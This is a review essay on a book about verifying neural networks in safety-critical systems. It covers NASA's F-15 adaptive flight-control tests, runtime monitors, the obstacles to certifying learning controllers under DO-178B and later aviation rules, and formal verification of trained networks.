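Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports that adaptation clearly helped here. At the strongest setting flown with the network, the measured margins imply that it would have taken a 44 per cent drop in the pitch loop's gain to make the aircraft unstable with adaptation, compared with 18 per cent without it.

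However, the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model better, but the loop's gain had risen again, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule acted only on tracking error and did not measure the stability margin. Bosworth had to pick average weights "somewhat arbitrarily" to calculate most of the margins, so those margins describe the controller at one stage of its learning.

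### Checking the network while it runs

Flight tests can sample only a few of the states that a learning controller may reach. The opening survey, *Application of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems* (Schumann, Gupta and Liu, 2010), has a section on ways to verify and validate neural networks. The works it cites include Lyapunov analyses by Yerramalla, Fuller and Cukic, a 1992 method by Leonard, Kramer and Ungar for putting error bounds on a network's output, and the editors' own monitoring tools.

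Jacklin and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the survey, cover a similar field in more detail. Static analysis programs search source code for mistakes such as variables used before they have a value. Model checkers check every sequence of states that a program can reach, which suits the logic that switches a controller on and off. They are less suited to weights, which can take any value in a range. Engineers depend heavily on simulation to test the learning itself, but Jacklin and colleagues point out that testing can never show the absence of errors.

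A monitor has an easier task because it only has to check the network's current behavior. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* presents a monitor that puts an error bar around each output of the IFCS network. It calculates the error bar from the history of training data and the network's current weights, using Bayesian statistics to give the weights a range of plausible values. The error bar is wide if those values produce very different outputs.

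For a network that calculates a weighted sum y = wᵀb of its inputs b, the textbook formula for the variance of the output is

s² = σ² + bᵀSb

Here σ² is the error that remains even with the best weights, and S describes how uncertain the weights are. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies within about 1.96s of the output with 95 per cent probability. The second term grows when the aircraft moves in ways that the training data hardly cover.

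Gupta and Schumann simulated a healthy aircraft and two cases of a stuck control surface. The error bars were much wider after the failures, and widest in a case close to the limit of stability, where the network's output swung up and down. In a canard failure simulated by Gupta and colleagues, the interval widened at the failure and narrowed again as the network learned.

According to Jacklin and colleagues, the tool's output can serve as a signal to stop or restart learning. The threshold is hard to choose, however, because confidence falls just after a failure, when the aircraft most needs the network to learn. A monitor that froze the weights at the first wide error bar could prevent recovery.

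Liu designed the two checks in the 2005 thesis for Dynamic Cell Structures, the earlier IFCS network. The input check is a novelty detector, which learns a boundary around normal flight data and flags anything outside it. It uses support vector data description, which needs only examples of normal flight, so nobody has to list the possible failures in advance. The method's computing time normally grows with the cube of the number of data points n. Liu split the data into parts and combined the results, which reduced the growth to n^(3/2) log n and made the detector fast enough for use in flight. The output check is a validity index that rates each of the network's predictions. In experiments with IFCS, it revealed poor fits in regions where the network had few data or had not learned enough.

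In the book's chapter on car engines, Djurdjanovic and colleagues model their approach on the immune system because it can react to intruders it has not encountered before. They apply the approach to an electronic throttle, which controls the engine's air supply, and to the motion of the crankshaft. They separate detecting and locating a fault from diagnosing it, which is useful because detection requires only a description of normal behaviour, while diagnosis requires some knowledge of the particular fault. They also consider how a control system might reconfigure itself after a fault.

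None of these monitors can show that a network is right. Learning can settle on weights that are better than all similar ones but much worse than the best available, and Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence tool cannot distinguish such weights from the best ones. The error bars also depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. In Pilot B's bad flights, the roll network's weights hardly changed during the formation task, so a monitor that checked only whether the weights had settled would probably have missed the problem.

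A warning is also useful only if something safe can take over. When the F-15's monitors disengaged the network, the simulated failure ended too, so the pilot had a healthy aircraft with conventional controls. After a real jam, the conventional controller would have to fly the damaged aircraft, possibly in the conditions the engineers had added the network to handle.

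## Certification, and how the book was received

NASA tested its learning controller on a research aircraft flown by test pilots, using simulated failures that NASA could switch off. A manufacturer would need FAA certification to put such a controller in an airliner, and nobody had obtained it for an adaptive flight controller when the book appeared. Jacklin (2008) examined the obstacles to certification in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*.

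### What DO-178B asked for

RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations, issued DO-178B in 1992 as guidance on developing airborne software. The FAA accepted it as one way to show that software was fit to fly. A developer could in theory propose another way, but nobody had defined one, so engineers generally treated DO-178B as a set of requirements. It covered all airborne software and made no special provision for software that learns.

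DO-178B grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. A controller with full command of an airliner's tail would normally be level A. At every level that affects safety, the guidance is mainly about the development process. Developers write testable requirements, and decide on the tests and pass criteria before writing any code. They also keep records that let an outsider follow the whole process.

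A requirement for a conventional controller might specify how far the right tail surface should move at a certain speed and stick position, which a tester can check. Engineers can require a learning controller to keep the aircraft controllable after a jam, but they cannot specify in advance which weights the network should reach.

### The six harder topics

Jacklin divided DO-178B into 25 topics and marked six as harder for adaptive systems. Four are performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, and test cases and procedures. The other two are the certification plan and the records of the software's life cycle, which are harder partly because they build on the requirements and tests. The remaining 19, such as source code and problem reports, are about as hard for adaptive systems as for other flight software, although Jacklin expects the safety assessment to become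 more complex.

Engineers cannot write the requirements for an adaptive controller in terms of the usual stability margins, because its gains keep changing. They also have to decide when the controller should operate. Jacklin suggests that a controller that the pilot switches on might count as a pilot's aid and be placed in a lower safety category. His example is a Garmin autopilot for Cirrus aircraft, which is certified as a pilot's tool and can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll at the press of a button. A controller of this kind would help with some upsets, but probably not with damage that leaves the pilot no time to switch it on.

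Verification is difficult because a network may have no single correct set of weights. Suppose two sensors on a wing always measure the same acceleration a, and a neuron computes w₁a + w₂a. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the output, so weights of 1 and 3 work as well as 2 and 2. A test that compared the weights with stored correct values would reject a working controller. Jacklin proposes testing learning rules separately on artificial aircraft models that have one known solution. Success would show that a rule works under ideal conditions, but not that it works on a real aircraft.

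Simulation avoids the question of correct weights by testing the whole aircraft, but it needs many runs. Testing every combination of three parameters with five values each takes 5³ = 125 runs. (Jacklin's paper gives 243, which is 3⁵.) Ten such parameters take almost ten million. For a learning controller, the parameters include its starting weights and learning rates as well as the aircraft's speed, height and weight. NASA had a tool called RASCLE that could find unstable regions in fewer runs by moving through the parameters in the direction in which stability fell fastest.

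DO-178B also advises some redundancy in safety-critical software, preferably two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals an error. But two learning controllers may take different routes to the same final state, so they can disagree along the way even when neither has failed.

In Jacklin's view, stability proofs do not fill these gaps. A Lyapunov proof does not guarantee how fast the controller learns, and a controller that learns too slowly may be useless in an emergency. Few engineers can follow such proofs, so the officials who have to approve the software may not accept them. Jacklin thought it "highly possible" that this kind of analysis would never provide enough assurance for certification. Stability analysis is still a large part of the chapter he wrote with Nguyen two years later.

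Jacklin thought developers could make progress either by narrowing what the controller has to do until they can specify and test it, or by adding monitors that check it in flight. He also suggested a safety case, a document already used in the European nuclear industry that lists every hazard and explains how the developers control it. He doubted that following every best practice proves a system safe, but added that software developed in the spirit of DO-178B might also turn out to be unsafe.

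### Whether existing methods are enough

Some software developers disagreed with this argument. Jacklin cites a 2005 conference talk by Santhanam for their view that ordinary assurance methods can satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. This view has some merit, because a learning rule is ordinary code, and if its starting weights are fixed, the same inputs always produce the same outputs. An engineer can write a requirement for the rule, trace the code to it and test that the code does the arithmetic correctly.

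Jacklin replies that developers can write the required documents, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether the plans in them are adequate. The FAA judges this together with a designated engineering representative, an expert who works out the certification process with the agency. Without an earlier certified adaptive controller for comparison, they have little basis for a decision.

This reply shows that nobody knew how much evidence would be enough, not that the existing methods fail. One successful application might have changed that. The F-15 flights are a better argument against Santhanam's side. The dead zone that kept the roll network from correcting itself was part of the design, so code that implemented it perfectly would have passed verification. The engineers' mistake was in choosing when the network should learn, and they discovered its effect only with a pilot in the loop.

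Nguyen and Jacklin return to these difficulties in the book. In his paper on hybrid control, Nguyen cites their chapter when he calls the lack of a formal certification process a major hurdle, which he attributes to the lack of well-defined measures of performance and stability. Jacklin also draws on a similarly titled 2007 conference paper that he and Nguyen wrote. They had found that engineers must search for acceptable learning gains by trial and error, which makes it hard to set test values in advance.

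Nguyen's list of technical challenges includes two that the proofs in the book mostly do not cover. One is that control surfaces can only move so far and so fast, so a controller may keep learning from errors that no command could remove. The other is that pitch and roll are coupled after damage, and the controller may learn to correct one faster than the other. Adaptive control did find a use in weapons, where the requirements are different. Nguyen mentions a controller that the US Air Force and Boeing developed for a guided bomb.

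### The rules since 2010

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reported that the new version still did not address adaptive flight control and that no such software had certification for commercial airspace. His review names five gaps:

- design requirements for adaptive controllers
- proofs of stability
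- standard high-fidelity simulations
- monitoring during operation
- a certification plan

Nguyen takes the list from Jacklin's paper. It indicates that a specialist at the same NASA centre still considered the gaps open ten years later, but it does not independently confirm Jacklin's analysis. In 2009 NASA had proposed measures for stability margin, transient performance, steady-state error and control limits, but according to Nguyen these still needed validation in simulations and flight tests. He also complained that academics and flight control engineers had different interests, and advised designers to use as few adaptive parameters as possible.

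Since then, regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, but mostly for networks that stop learning before they go into use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance in March 2024. This issue covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and to a lesser extent unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no such answers. EASA does not yet have methods for meeting some of the objectives at the highest levels, so it initially accepts supervised learning only below levels A and B, and unsupervised learning only at level D, near the bottom of the scale.

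EASA proposed formal specifications on 10 November 2025, according to its status paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA 2026). EASA says in Halldale's article on the proposal, *Navigating the Runway*, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled, documented process. An airline could therefore have a network retrained in response to a jammed tail only after the aircraft had landed.

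The specifications do not yet apply to particular kinds of equipment. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards such requirements.

EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a draft third issue of the guidance. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and operations with no human present. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow the learning in flight that the book discusses, because a developer can do all the training in a simulator and then freeze the result.

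The industry standard is narrower. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have had a joint committee on the subject since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that allows only supervised learning completed before deployment, and nothing above level C. The committee wants to limit risk "by preventing online learning". It treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or neither, so the draft does not cover a controller that was correct at take-off but has since learned something wrong.

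The first SAE ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's page for the working group, WG-114, still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. A report on how reinforcement learning might fit in is due in mid-2027.

In the United States, the FAA's roadmap of July 2024 distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and calls for separate methods of assurance. According to the roadmap, as quoted in Urban Air Mobility News, developers can assure learned AI "as part of the system design and validation". The FAA suggests gaining experience first in experimental aircraft and small drones, where the level of assurance can be lower than for scheduled passenger flights. Unlike the developers Jacklin was answering, the FAA holds that the safety of machine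 learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance", as it states on its *Technical Discipline* page on the subject.

The book's main subject therefore remains outside the European rules and the joint standard, which deal with continual change by forbidding it.

### Citations and the publisher's claims

The book has had a modest readership among researchers, judging by its citations. In 2026 Crossref, a registry to which publishers submit reference lists, showed 15 citations for the opening survey, 7 for Yu's chapter on pruning networks and 3 for the chapter on the F-15 flight tests. The true numbers are probably higher, because Crossref misses many theses and technical reports. The F-15 chapter had the fewest citations of the three, although it has the rarest evidence in the book, from an aircraft that flew with a learning controller. The book also serves as a reference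 on the certification problem, as in Nguyen's paper on hybrid control, though Nguyen is citing his own chapter there.

Springer's description calls the volume edited by Schumann and Liu "the first book directly addressing" the methods that neural networks need to pass strict verification and validation standards. But Springer had published Taylor's *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (2006) more than four years earlier. That book came out of research for NASA's software verification facility and covers neural networks in safety-critical and mission-critical uses, including risk and hazard analysis. Its description also promises a comprehensive guide to follow. In 2007, Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published guidance on verifying and validating neural networks, which the opening survey of the 2010 book cites.

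One could defend the claim as referring only to standards that a regulator enforces. Taylor's book, according to its description, appeared when no standards for verifying neural networks existed. But the description of the 2010 volume also says the book explains "how to pass the tests", and no adaptive system had yet passed them in flight control, the book's main field.

Springer also promises "a new adaptive structure of V&V" that differs from both the statistical quality methods used for large systems and approaches based on theorems. No chapter title mentions such a structure, and little of the book is explicitly about V&V. Several chapters rely on Lyapunov proofs, which are themselves based on theorems. The phrase may refer to the combination of proof, simulation and monitoring used throughout the F-15 work, but that is a generous reading. The list of applications is also a little misleading,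 because it features steam turbines prominently although no chapter is about them.

### Later work on trained networks

Much of the later research on verifying neural networks dealt with the easier case of fixed weights and developed much stronger methods for it. A well-known example is *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, a program that checks networks whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is known which neurons output zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a computer can determine whether any input in a given range breaks a safety rule.

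Take a network with two such neurons, made up for illustration:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The rule is that y must never exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 2. If x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is above 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1. These two cases cover every input, so the rule always holds, which no number of separate tests could have shown. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of that size, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, without examining most of the cases.

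If the small network learns and the weight on its second neuron changes from −1 to −0.9, the output at x = 2 becomes 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which breaks the rule. The earlier proof applied only to the old weights. For a controller like the one on the F-15, such a proof would have to cover every set of weights the network might reach, or a computer would have to repeat it after each change.
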